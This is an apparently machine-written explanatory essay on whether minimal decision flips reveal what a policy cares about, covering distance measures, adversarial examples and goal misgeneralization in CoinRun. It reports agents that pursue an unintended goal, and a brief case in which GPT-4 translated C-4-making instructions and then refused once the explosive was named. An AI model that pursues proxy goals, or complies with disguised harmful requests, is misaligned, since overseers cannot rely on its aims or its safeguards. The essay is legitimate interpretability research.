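# Whether the Smallest Input Change That Flips a Decision Reveals What a Policy Cares About

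## What a decision flip is and what “cares about” can mean

In machine learning, a policy is a function from what a system observes to the action it takes. Examples include a bank's lending rule, a neural network that plays a video game, and a language model that decides which file to open next. A large network contains millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell why it acts as it does just by reading them. Researchers therefore often test a policy by changing its input and checking whether its action changes. A decision flip occurs when a change to the input makes the policy choose a different action.

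If a small change to one object in the picture flips the decision from "go left" to "go right", the policy seems to have been responding to that object, and perhaps pursuing it. Whether that conclusion is correct depends on exactly what we mean by it.

### Policies, boundaries and flips

Suppose a bank scores loan applications by adding the applicant's yearly income, in thousands, to four times the number of years in the current job. It lends if the total reaches 40. An applicant who earns 30,000 and started the job a year ago scores 34, so the bank refuses. The input is the completed form. Income and time in the job are features, properties of the input that a policy could respond to. The forms that score exactly 40 make up the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the policy switches from one action to another. The applicant's margin, the gap between the scores of the chosen action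 and the next-best action, is six points.

An intervention deliberately changes one feature and holds the others fixed. Either of two interventions would get this applicant the loan, adding 6,000 to their income or 18 months to their time in the job. The smallest flip is whichever is closer to the original form, and that depends on a distance measure, which is a rule for how large each change is. Nothing on the form settles whether 6,000 in income is a bigger change than 18 months. Customers may receive such flips as counterfactual explanations, such as “had you earned 6,000 more, we would have lent”.

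Let s(a, x) be the score that a policy gives to action a on input x, and let a* be the action with the highest score on x. The margin is s(a*, x) minus the highest score among the other actions. The smallest flip is the input x′ that minimises the distance d(x, x′) among inputs on which the policy chooses an action other than a*.

Game-playing agents fit the same description with a much longer form. In CoinRun, a platform game, a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies, buzzsaws and pits of lava, and collects a coin. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, trained a network on it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy so that it collects more reward. At each step the network receives one colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers, and gives a probability to each of nine actions. (Three of the nine do nothing, so some flips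 would make no difference to the character at all.)

The input change that flips such an agent's decision can be tiny. *Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) shows a single-pixel change switching an agent's action from right to left in Breakout, an Atari game in which a paddle returns a ball. The changed input is an adversarial example, meaning an input altered slightly, often invisibly to people, so that a model gets it wrong.

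The inference at issue is that a policy cares about a feature if the smallest change that flips its decision alters that feature. This seems like common sense in the loan example, but in Breakout it implies that the agent cares about one pixel.

### Sensitivity, use and aim

Part of the trouble lies in the words “cares about”, which can stand for claims of very different strength.

The weakest meaning of "cares about" is sensitivity, which means that the decision changes with the feature. One flip proves this, at least for the input where it occurred. The Breakout agent is sensitive to that pixel in that frame, odd as this may seem.

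Saying that a policy uses a feature is a stronger claim. It means that the policy's computation relies on that feature in its normal situations. The bank's form might have an old staff-code field, worth ten points, that every applicant has left blank. Typing in a code would flip the refusal, and by many distance measures this would be the smallest flip. Yet the field has never made a difference between one real applicant and another. To establish use, an investigator has to intervene on the feature, or on the part of the network that carries it, in ordinary situations and see the decisions respond as predicted.

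Hilton and colleagues did this for the buzzsaws in CoinRun. They found a pattern of activity in a middle layer that appeared to detect buzzsaws, and edited the network's weights to blind it to that pattern. Over 10,000 levels, the share that the agent failed by hitting a buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while failures from other causes hardly changed. This is good evidence that the agent used the pattern to avoid buzzsaws, because the edit mainly increased the type of failure they expected. The network must also have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws, because the unedited agent failed 32.20% of levels by hitting one when the researchers made them invisible in the game.

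Aim is a still stronger sense of "cares about", and it concerns outcomes. A policy aims at an outcome if it acts in order to bring that outcome about. The outcome comes after the action and may not correspond to anything in the input. For example, a bank lends in order to get its money back with interest, but the application form has no box for whether the applicant will repay. Searching the form for the smallest change that flips the decision can therefore identify income or months in the job, but not repayment.

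### When an outcome counts as intended

To test what an agent is aiming for, we need to separate the outcomes it intends from side effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a causal way to do this. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided that action were also guaranteed to bring about the outcome. More loosely, the agent would act differently if the outcome were already guaranteed. Alice waters her plants so that they grow, and she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the fire. He intended to get the money, because he would not have started the fire if the money were coming anyway. Destroying the car was a side effect, since he would have started the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed without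 it.

The formal version compares two expected utilities, utility being a number for how good things turn out for the agent. Let π be the policy the agent follows, π̂ an alternative, and Y a set of outcomes. The agent intends the outcomes in Y if

E[utility under π] ≤ E[utility under π̂, with Y held at the values it would take under π],

and if no smaller set would do. The set matters because people often act for several reasons at once. Someone may give to charity to help others, to look generous and to save tax, and would keep the money if only one of these were on offer. The requirement that the set be minimal keeps out the charity's newsletter, which also arrives but is no part of the reason.

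Since nobody can inspect an artificial agent's utilities directly, Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version, which tests whether the policy changes when the outcome is fixed in the environment. They prove that this version agrees with the utility-based one if the agent acts optimally under every such intervention and changes its policy only when the change is strictly better. Real systems meet that condition only roughly, at best.

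This test also looks for a decision flip, but the investigator chooses the change in advance for what it guarantees, regardless of its size. In the smallest-flip method, the distance measure determines the change. A rich relative's promise to cover the debt would secure repayment, so a loan officer who cares about repayment would then lend. The loan would still be refused under the bank's scoring rule, because the form has no field for such a promise. Taken on its own, the rule is only sensitive to certain inputs, even though the bank that uses it aims to be repaid.

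The behavioural test can also mislead, because an intervention meant to secure an outcome may change other things as well. Ward and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4. It complied, but refused when they added that the user already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped translating once that outcome was secured. More probably, the added sentence changed the response by naming the explosive, which either let the model recognise what it was translating or made it favour caution over helpfulness.

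### The coin that moved

CoinRun became a standard example in this field through an experiment by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin, the only source of reward, always lay against a wall at the right-hand end. When they then placed the coin at random, the agents still dodged obstacles with skill but generally ran past it to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization: in new situations, the agent keeps its abilities but appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was trained on. The reward was correctly specified, but “get the coin” and “go right” earned exactly the same during training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) still uses the coin to illustrate that this can happen without a fault in the reward.

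An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident, so its raw success rate means little without a comparison. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested their trained agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that could not see the coin and only moved and jumped rightwards got it in 55.50%. With that many levels, the gap of 3.63 points is too large to be chance, but it need not reflect any interest in the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the trained agent just died or got stuck less often, and they show it jumping endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which a policy would miss a coin it could not see. Their agents missed the coin slightly less often than that, so a weak attraction to the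 coin remains possible.

It is harder to say what the agent aimed at instead. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) attribute a goal to a system when its behaviour can be viewed as performing that task well. They note that several goals may fit the same behaviour, and that the network need not represent any of them. For example, “reach the far wall” and “go right” fit the CoinRun agent's behaviour equally well. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going. Reaching the wall did not change what the agent did, so by the causal test the wall was not its aim either.

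Ward and colleagues apply their definition to the coin itself. When the coin was directly in front of the agent, and so virtually guaranteed, the agent still headed for the end of the level, so by their definition it did not intend to get the coin. They checked the coin only on its own because checking every combination of outcomes is not feasible. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course, and they conclude that it intended to get the coin. Training does not need much variety. *CoinRun videos*, a page accompanying the work of Shah and colleagues, reports that training with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level produced an agent that fetched it from any position. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels helped greatly.

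These older results come from small networks without memory, and the 2% figure has not carried over to other games. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built grid mazes in which a mouse looks for cheese that usually lies in one corner. Under standard training, the mouse kept heading for the corner until about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. In a second maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, the mouse stopped heading for the dish once about 1% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere.

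They also prove that training can fail to teach the intended goal when few levels distinguish it from the wrong one. If the return on each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the two goals differ on only a fraction α of levels, a policy that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most α on average. Training that stops within α of the best possible score may therefore settle on that policy. Their remedy is to keep choosing the levels where the policy's return is furthest below the best it could have achieved. This made the mouse more robust in most cases, though in a game of keys and chests one version did worse than standard training.

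The latest work measures such goals by offering agents choices. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, some of them on two goals in succession. For 276 pairs of objects, they recorded which one each agent reached first. The choices were fairly consistent, since a single score per object predicted the preferred object 89.73% of the time in pairs left out of the fitting. Shape generally counted for more than colour, and preferences learnt in the first stage persisted through the second. But a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to reach a yellow line favoured colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of trials. Because agents don't always favour the same feature, an agent's aim has to be tested in situations where the candidate goals conflict.

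### One jump, three answers

The CoinRun agent shows how much the three readings can differ. Suppose it is running towards a ledge and gives "right" a probability of 0.41 and "jump right" 0.39. With so slim a margin, changing a few pixels might well turn the run into a jump. Agents trained by reinforcement learning can be fragile in this way. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work in which adversarial changes to such agents' observations made them perform arbitrarily badly. The flip would establish that the CoinRun agent is sensitive to those few pixels. If they were specks in the sky, it would not suggest that the agent uses ledges to time its jumps, but if they lay along the lip of the platform, it would, and an edit like the one for buzzsaws could check that.

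The coin may have little effect on the agent's decisions. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained helper programs to decide when a CoinRun agent should hand over to an expert. A helper that received the raw image called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A helper that received only the agent's own late-stage representation of the image called 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. That is probably too strong as a general claim about CoinRun agents, since Hilton and colleagues found a coin detector in a middle layer of their network, and a coin-coloured patch of background once raised the network's estimate of success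 from 95% to 98%. But that estimate does not determine the agent's actions, so a network can detect the coin, and even respond to it in one of its outputs, while the character runs past it.

The smallest flip also wouldn't reliably distinguish this agent from one that does pursue the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places has to clear the same ledges, and changing the same few pixels might switch it from running to jumping. The two agents could have exactly the same smallest flip and behave differently only once someone moved the coin.

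## How the smallest flip is found and why the distance measure matters

Finding the smallest flip is an optimisation problem. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, stated it for image classifiers in terms of r, the change to the input x. For a policy, the problem is to

minimise ‖r‖ such that the policy's action on x + r differs from its action on x.

The bars mean "the size of", and size depends on the distance measure. Euclidean distance is the straight-line length of the change. The largest-change measure is how far the most altered input moved. The sum measure adds up how far all the inputs moved, in either direction. Some researchers count the inputs that changed, however far each one moved. By that count, Qu and colleagues needed to change only one pixel in Breakout.

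### A score with fixed weights

For a simple enough policy, the answer takes a few lines of algebra. Suppose the policy has two actions and computes

f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + c,

taking one action when f is below 0 and the other when it is 0 or more. A change r shifts the score by w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ, and the decision flips once this shift makes up |f(x)|, the distance of the score from 0.

Under the sum measure, moving input i by one unit adds one to the distance and shifts the score by |wᵢ|. The input with the largest absolute weight shifts the score most per unit of distance, so the smallest flip moves only that input, by |f(x)| / max|wᵢ|.

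Under the largest-change measure, once one input has moved by some amount, the others can move just as far without increasing the distance. The smallest flip therefore moves every input by the same amount, |f(x)| / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), up or down depending on the sign of that input's weight.

Euclidean distance squares the change in each input, so one large change adds more distance than several small ones with the same total, and the smallest flip tends to spread the change across inputs. The shortest line to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so each input changes in proportion to its weight: r = −f(x)w / (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

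If a policy's score is 3a + b − 6 and a and b both equal 1, the score is −2, so a flip has to raise it by 2. If b is then recorded in a unit ten times larger, such as centimetres instead of millimetres, its value drops from 1 to 0.1 and its weight rises from 1 to 10, so every decision stays the same. The table shows the smallest flip before and after this change, with both columns in the old units for comparison.

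| Distance measure | Smallest flip | Smallest flip after b's unit grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | a up 0.6, b up 0.2 | a up 0.06, b up 1.83 |
| Largest change | a up 0.5, b up 0.5 | a up 0.15, b up 1.54 |
| Sum of changes | a up 0.67 | b up 2 |

If these flips showed what the policy cares about, the first column would mean that it cares mostly about a, equally about both, or only about a, depending on the distance measure. With the new unit, the sum measure would mean that it cares only about b. Counting changed inputs avoids the problem of units, but it produces a tie, because raising a by 0.67 and raising b by 2 each change one input.

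### Putting features on a common scale

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) show the same effect in a real network in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for the smallest change that would bring a student's prediction to the average. One student had a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39. With plain squared Euclidean distance, the grade average fell to 1.5 and the exam score barely moved. When they adjusted for how widely each feature varies among students, the grade average stayed near 3.0 and the exam score fell to 34. With the sum measure, also adjusted, only the exam score changed. Grade averages cover a few points and exam scores cover dozens, so a drastic change in grades counted as small under the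 unadjusted measure, which produced a grade average of 8.4 for another student.

Researchers usually deal with this by rescaling. Wachter and colleagues recommend the sum measure, with each change divided by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how far values typically lie from the median. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019) adopts the same scaling for numbers. It finds no clear notion of distance between categories, such as types of job, and counts any change of category as 1. *ReasonX* (2026), a tool for explaining classifiers, offers both the sum and the largest-change measure, and rescales each numerical feature so that its range has length 1. With that scaling, a single very high income in the data would make ordinary changes in income count for less.

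All these scales come from the data, and *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) calls the result somewhat arbitrary. In one lender's data, a year in the job might count as much as 5,000 of income, and in a competitor's, 10,000, so the two lenders could explain the same refusal differently. The loan applicant described earlier needed either 6,000 more income or 18 more months in the job. Under the sum measure, these changes tie if a year in the job counts as exactly 4,000 of income. If it counts as more, the smallest flip is the change in income, and if it counts as less, the smallest flip is the change in time, even though the bank's rule stays the same.

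Barocas and colleagues would rather measure a change by how much money, effort or time it takes the applicant. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) points out that the standard measures approximate this poorly. They treat a monthly raise of $700 as equally hard for someone earning $8,000 and someone earning $1,200. They also treat getting worse as no easier than getting better. Measuring a change by how many people in the population the applicant would overtake reduces the first problem but not the second.

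When the purpose is advice, the distance measure should reflect how much effort a change would take the applicant. That standard doesn't apply to a game-playing agent, whose inputs may be pixels that nobody has to work to change. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that the chosen measure may not match the similarity the policy itself uses, and that relying on any distance measure may be unsound. It proposes scoring a change by how likely it is. This avoids an arbitrary choice about how to weigh changes in different features against each other, but it requires a good model of which inputs occur.

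### Following a curved boundary

A neural network's decision boundary bends, so no formula gives the nearest point on it. DeepFool, the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, gets there by repeated approximation:

1. Work out the gradient at the current input, meaning how fast the score changes as each input moves.
2. Pretend that the score is a weighted sum with those rates as its weights, and step to the boundary that this sum would have.
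3. If the action has not changed, repeat from the new point.

The steps often end on the boundary itself, so the method finally lengthens the total change by 2% to push it across.

With more than two actions, the method does this for every other action and steps towards the nearest, which may not be the runner-up. Suppose "jump right" trails "right" by 0.02 and a unit of change closes 0.01 of that gap, while "left" trails by 0.30 and a unit closes 0.60. "Jump right" is then two units away and "left" only half a unit. A small gap between the top two actions therefore does not guarantee that the boundary is close, or that the runner-up is the action across it.

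Other methods replace the strict requirement with a penalty. Wachter and colleagues minimise the distance plus a term that grows as the output misses its target, and they increase that term's weight until the output is close enough. Qu and colleagues use no gradients. They choose a pixel's position and value with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best guesses and needs only the probabilities that the policy gives to each action.

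Limits on input values also affect which features a flip can change. In *SparseFool*, Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) ran DeepFool with the sum measure on a large image classifier. It flipped almost every image by changing 0.037% of the pixels on average, but many of the new values were brighter or darker than a real pixel can be. When they cut those values back to the valid range, only 13% of the flips still worked. Their own method changes the pixel with the largest weight until it reaches its limit, then moves to the next. A heavily weighted pixel that is already white cannot get brighter, so the flip has to use others. They chose the sum measure because finding the fewest pixels that can flip a decision is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

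None of these searches is certain to find the smallest flip. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge this about DeepFool, though they believe the flips it finds are close to the smallest. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured how close a good gradient search comes. They trained a network with fewer than 100 hidden units to read handwritten digits, then looked for the smallest flip from each of ten images to each of its nine wrong answers. To find it, they used a program that can prove whether any flip exists within a given distance, and narrowed that distance step by step. Under the largest-change measure, the true smallest flips were about 12% shorter on average than those the gradient search had found, and in many cases 30% or 40% shorter. The gradient search had been drawn towards a local minimum, a flip smaller than any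 other near it but larger than the smallest one overall. Restarting from random points nearby did not help much.

Even on such a small network, the proof program finished only 38 of the 90 cases under the largest-change measure and 6 of 90 under the sum measure. Such proofs are still not available for large networks. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Frontiers* that each search gives only an upper limit on the true distance, and that different methods, or different settings of one method, may return different flips for the same input. They run many methods and keep the shortest flip found.

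An error of 12% in the length may not matter much when measuring how fragile a network is. It matters more when trying to learn what the network cares about, because two flips of nearly equal length can alter quite different parts of the picture. Wachter and colleagues make use of this by restarting their search from random points and suggesting that the different local minima could serve as a varied set of explanations. That is reasonable for giving an applicant options, but several near-ties mean that the search has not identified the one feature a policy cares about.

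### Exact search in small worlds

When a policy faces a limited number of distinct situations, a program can check them one by one. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) does this for agents in simple grid games. Other researchers have used image generators to make flips for agents that see a screen, but *STACHE* works on a short list of factors that describe the state. Its distance measure adds up the differences in numeric factors, such as row and column, and adds 1 for each categorical factor that changes.

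The search is breadth-first, so it visits states in order of their distance from the start. If the policy takes the original action in a state, the search continues to that state's neighbours. If the action differs, the search records a flip and does not continue from that state. It cannot miss the smallest flip, because the policy takes the original action in every closer state and the search continues through all of them. The connected group of states that share the original action is called the robustness region. The search does not require access to the network's weights.

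In Taxi, one of the games Elashkin and Grumberg used, a cab on a five-by-five grid picks up a passenger at one of four landmarks and takes them to another. The state consists of the cab's row and column, the passenger's location and the destination, which makes 500 combinations. They compared an untrained policy, a half-trained one and a nearly optimal one. With the cab at the passenger's landmark, the untrained policy drove north into a wall, and its robustness region had nine states with no evident connection. Both trained policies picked the passenger up, and each of their regions had three states that differed only in the destination. This is what one would hope to see, since the destination has no bearing on whether to pick someone up. Moving the cab one cell, or the passenger to another landmark, made these policies drive instead.

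In another state, the cab had to drive south to reach the passenger. The half-trained policy went north, and its region was a single state, so any single step of change altered its action. The nearly optimal policy went south, with a region of 125 states. In MiniGrid, where an agent walks to a goal in an empty room, the agent's choice to move forward had a region of 16 states from one position and only two from another.

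Elashkin and Grumberg conclude that training narrows the regions for actions that need precision, such as picking up a passenger, and widens those for general navigation. That is plausible, but they show it for only one state of each kind. The size of a region is also hard to interpret by itself. They interpret a region of three states as precision in the trained taxi, a region of one state as confusion in the half-trained taxi, and a region of two states as brittleness in MiniGrid. They can tell these apart because they already know what a good agent would do. The distance to the smallest flip would have helped even less, because it was a single step in all of these cases, including the region of 125 states.

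They acknowledge that the results depend on the user's choice of factors. Describing the same game with different factors can change the distances and therefore the neighbours. In Taxi, the passenger's location is a category, so moving the passenger all the way across the grid counts as 1, the same as moving the cab by one cell. If the description gave the passenger's row and column instead, the nearest other landmark would be four steps away. Moving the cab would still be among the smallest flips for the pick-up, but moving the passenger to another landmark would not, even though the policy had not changed. The agent's direction in MiniGrid is also a category, so a half turn counts the same as a quarter turn.

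### The case for reading flips as importance

There is still a serious argument that flips show what matters to a decision. Elashkin and Grumberg point out that many explanation methods build a simpler imitation of the policy and explain the imitation, so the explanation can be wrong about the original. An exact flip is a fact about the policy itself. It also gives a concrete alternative situation, while other methods give only a score for each feature. In the pick-up state, the flips and the region together correctly separated what the decision depended on from what it didn't.

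Chapman-Rounds, Bhatt and colleagues (2021) argue in *FIMAP* that the smallest change points straight at the nearest decision boundary, so the features that make up most of it must also have contributed most to the original classification. Their method trains one network to imitate the model under study and another to produce small changes that flip the first network's answer. Once both are trained, the method explains a new case almost instantly.

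On 2,000 points from a standard artificial dataset, FIMAP's explanations had an average cosine similarity of 0.936 with those of LIME, a widely used method that fits a weighted sum to a model's behaviour around one input and presents the weights as the explanation. A similarity of 1 means that two explanations point in exactly the same direction. The algebra for fixed weights explains the agreement. FIMAP penalises the Euclidean size of a change, and the smallest flip is proportional to the weights under that measure but would not be under another. The 0.936 is also less impressive than it looks, because the dataset has only two features. In the worked example, the weights (3, 1) and the smallest flip under the sum measure, (0.67, 0), have a cosine similarity of 0.95, even though the flip does not change b.

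Agreement with LIME also shows only that both methods measure sensitivity, meaning how the output responds to small changes in the input. A feature the output is sensitive to may not have contributed to the decision, as with the bank's unused staff-code field. Collecting many flips does not solve this problem. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) tested a method that ranks features by how often they change across a set of flips. The method could not distinguish features the model used from features that had only changed alongside them, and the paper warns against such counts unless the flips are required to change few features. The problem is harder still when a decision has several causes.

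Chapman-Rounds and colleagues ask whether changes to different kinds of feature are comparable. In data on who earns more than $50,000, one of their flips made a man about four years older and changed his race from black to white, and they ask which change is more substantial. In their method the answer depends on two penalties that the user sets, one for changing categories and one for changing numbers. They made the penalty for categories twenty times the penalty for numbers, because otherwise the flips changed too many categories to be informative. This is a sensible way to get readable explanations, but it means the researchers' judgement of what looked informative helped decide which features came out as important.

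### An agent with an overriding rule

Suppose a delivery robot never passes within 5 metres of a pedestrian, and otherwise takes the cheaper route. Route A costs £8 and passes a pedestrian at 50 metres. Route B costs £10 and passes one at 60 metres, so the robot takes route A.

The robot would switch if the price of A rose by just over £2 (or the price of B fell by as much), or if the pedestrian near route A moved just over 45 metres closer. If a pound and a metre count as equal, a price change is by far the smallest flip under any of the three measures. An investigator who took it as a guide to what the robot cares about would conclude that it cares about money, and would miss the rule that no saving can override.

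Writing the prices in pence reverses the result. If a penny counts the same as a metre, the price change has a size of about 200 and the pedestrian's move has a size of 45, so the smallest flip now concerns safety. This result depends on a lucky choice of units, and it leaves out the price, which decides nearly every journey the robot makes. Neither choice of units shows that safety overrides price. To show that, an investigator would have to start with a pedestrian 4 metres from route A, then raise the price of route B to £100 or £1,000 and see that the robot still takes route B. Gradient-based explanations also miss the safety rule when the pedestrian is 50 metres away, because a small change in distance there doesn't affect the choice.

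In the law-school data, Wachter and colleagues restricted race to the two values that appear there. The smallest changes for black students then included becoming white, while those for white students did not change race, even though the same network made all the predictions. They conclude that a flip which changes someone's race shows that the prediction depended on it, but that a flip which leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant. Barocas and colleagues worry that searching for the easiest change could hide from applicants that a decision depended largely on something they cannot change, and mislead them into thinking that the outcome had been under their control.

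US credit law requires lenders to state the principal reasons for a refusal. The official guidance suggests that the lender can list the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average, which does not require finding the nearest boundary. Suppose successful applicants at the example bank earn 33,000 on average and have been in their jobs for six years. The refused applicant, with 30,000 and one year, is three points behind on income and twenty behind on time in the job. The principal reason is therefore the short time in the job, even if the smallest flip is a rise in income. This method would not uncover the robot's rule, because 50 metres may be an ordinary distance.

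In a version of the example with only whole pounds and metres, STACHE's exhaustive search would record every point where the robot stops choosing route A, including the threshold at 5 metres. Elashkin and Grumberg also provide a faster version for larger problems, which stops once it has found all the flips at the smallest distance. If a change of one pound counted the same as a change of one metre, this version would stop after finding the flip in price and miss the 5-metre threshold.

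## Why tiny changes flip decisions: accounts of brittle boundaries

The smallest change that flipped the delivery robot's decision at least involved price, which the robot does use. For networks that process images, the smallest such change is often a faint pattern spread over the whole picture, with no obvious connection to anything in it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the altered inputs adversarial examples. They looked for the smallest Euclidean change that made a classifier give a chosen wrong answer while keeping every pixel within its valid range. AlexNet, a photograph classifier, labelled various objects as ostriches after changes that averaged about 0.65% of the brightness range.

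Random noise flips far fewer decisions than tailored changes do. On handwritten digits, tailored changes of about 6% of the brightness range reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise about sixteen times stronger left accuracy at 51%, even though people could hardly read the digits. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as "pockets" in the space of inputs that random sampling would rarely find.

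An adversarial example, like any flip, proves that the network's decision is sensitive to the change. It may also show what the network uses to decide, depending on why the decision boundary lies so close to ordinary inputs. There are several explanations, and more than one may be true of the same network.

### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that a plain weighted sum is enough to produce adversarial examples, as long as it has many inputs. Suppose a policy's score is a weighted sum of n inputs, and the average absolute weight is a. Moving every input by ε, up or down depending on the sign of its weight, shifts the score by

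ε|w₁| + … + ε|wₙ| = εna.

Under the largest-change measure, this change has size ε regardless of the number of inputs n, but its effect grows in proportion to n. A CoinRun image has 12,288 numbers, each with 256 possible levels. If the average weight is 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, moving every number by one level shifts the score by 0.48, while moving a single number of average weight from 0 to 1 shifts it by only 0.01.

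The effect depends on every change pushing the score in the same direction. If each number moves one level up or down at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically shifts by about 0.004 (taking the weights to be equal in size). That is smaller than before by a factor of √12,288, or about 111. The same factor applies to distances. In d dimensions, a step in a random direction typically moves only 1/√d as far towards a flat boundary as a step straight at it, so the boundary is about √d times further away in that direction.

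Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved this for weighted sums and extended it to curved boundaries that are nearly flat around the input. For the photograph classifiers they tested, √d is about 400, so a network can withstand heavy noise even when the boundary is very close. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) derives the same scaling for other kinds of random noise.

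Fawzi and colleagues also studied searches limited to k of the input's d directions, chosen at random. The smallest change that flips the decision is then about √(d/k) times as long as it would be with every direction available. With 1% of the directions, it is only ten times as long, which may still be too faint to see. They tested this on 1,000 images for each of four combinations of network and dataset, and the average lengths were within 10% of the prediction.

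This makes it harder to read meaning into the smallest flip, because many other small changes that look nothing like it also flip the decision. Fawzi and colleagues allowed only changes built from faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", in various sizes and positions. The altered picture looked the same as the original, but the network classified it as a pineapple. This flip doesn't show that the network cares about those words.

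Such a flip does show how near the boundary is at that point and which way it faces. For a weighted sum, this gives information about the weights, but it may not help a person much. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a weighted-sum model to tell 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. Moving every pixel by a quarter of its range, in the direction set by the sign of its weight, raised the error rate to 99%. The pattern of changes comes directly from the model's weights, yet Goodfellow and colleagues note that people would not readily connect it with 3s and 7s.

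The arithmetic is not in dispute, but how well it describes deep networks is less clear. Many are piecewise linear, meaning that they act as one weighted sum in one region of inputs and as a different sum in the next. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many such regions, significantly more than a path in a random direction. It concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. I think the measurements of Fawzi and colleagues suggest that this conclusion goes too far, since a boundary made of many small pieces can still be nearly flat overall.

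High dimension also doesn't make brittleness inevitable. When Goodfellow and colleagues added adversarial examples to a digit classifier's training, its error rate on new adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, even though the images had the same number of pixels as before.

A more recent account, *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026), studies the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. The researchers sampled this set by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels until the network was confident. For a standard classifier of small colour images, the samples varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while real images of one class vary along only 10 to 20. If the set of "cat" inputs extends along nearly every dimension, any picture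 is close to it.

Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were harder to fool. Even the most robust network had regions of about 250 dimensions, and most samples still looked like noise. In a few classes, whose regions had roughly 80 to 140 dimensions, the samples resembled horses, dogs or deer.

The dimension count partly reflects how close the region is to random noise. Noise already varies along all 3,072 dimensions, so if a short step from it reaches the region, the samples will vary along nearly all of them too. The samples themselves are more informative, because they show that a network can be confident about inputs that look nothing like the class. A change that flips "run" to "jump" may therefore produce an image quite unlike any in which the agent normally jumps.

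### Directions the training data never use

The bank's staff-code field, which every applicant left blank, has a counterpart in neural networks. Suppose a policy's score is

x₁ + 0.05z₁ + … + 0.05z₁₀,₀₀₀,

and it takes one action when the score is positive and another when it is negative. The weight of 1 on x₁ comes from training. The other 10,000 inputs were zero in every training example. Gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so these weights never moved from their initial value of 0.05.

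At x₁ = 1, with the other inputs at zero, the score is 1. Among inputs like those in training, only lowering x₁ by 1 flips the decision. But the squared weights add up to 1 + 10,000 × 0.05² = 26, so the smallest change that flips it, measured by Euclidean distance, has length 1/√26, or 0.196. This change lowers x₁ by 0.038 and each of the other inputs by 0.0019. The other inputs, which have never affected a decision, account for 25/26, or 96%, of its squared length.

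The sum measure would give the right answer here, because x₁ has the largest weight. It would fail if just one unused input had kept an initial weight above 1, as it did with the staff code.

Real images rarely have thousands of inputs that are always zero, but they do have many off-data directions, which are ways of changing the input along which the training data hardly varied. For example, if two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness, making one brighter and the other darker is an off-data direction. In CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, 216 of the 3,072 dimensions account for 95% of the variance, and the other 2,856 account for only 5%.

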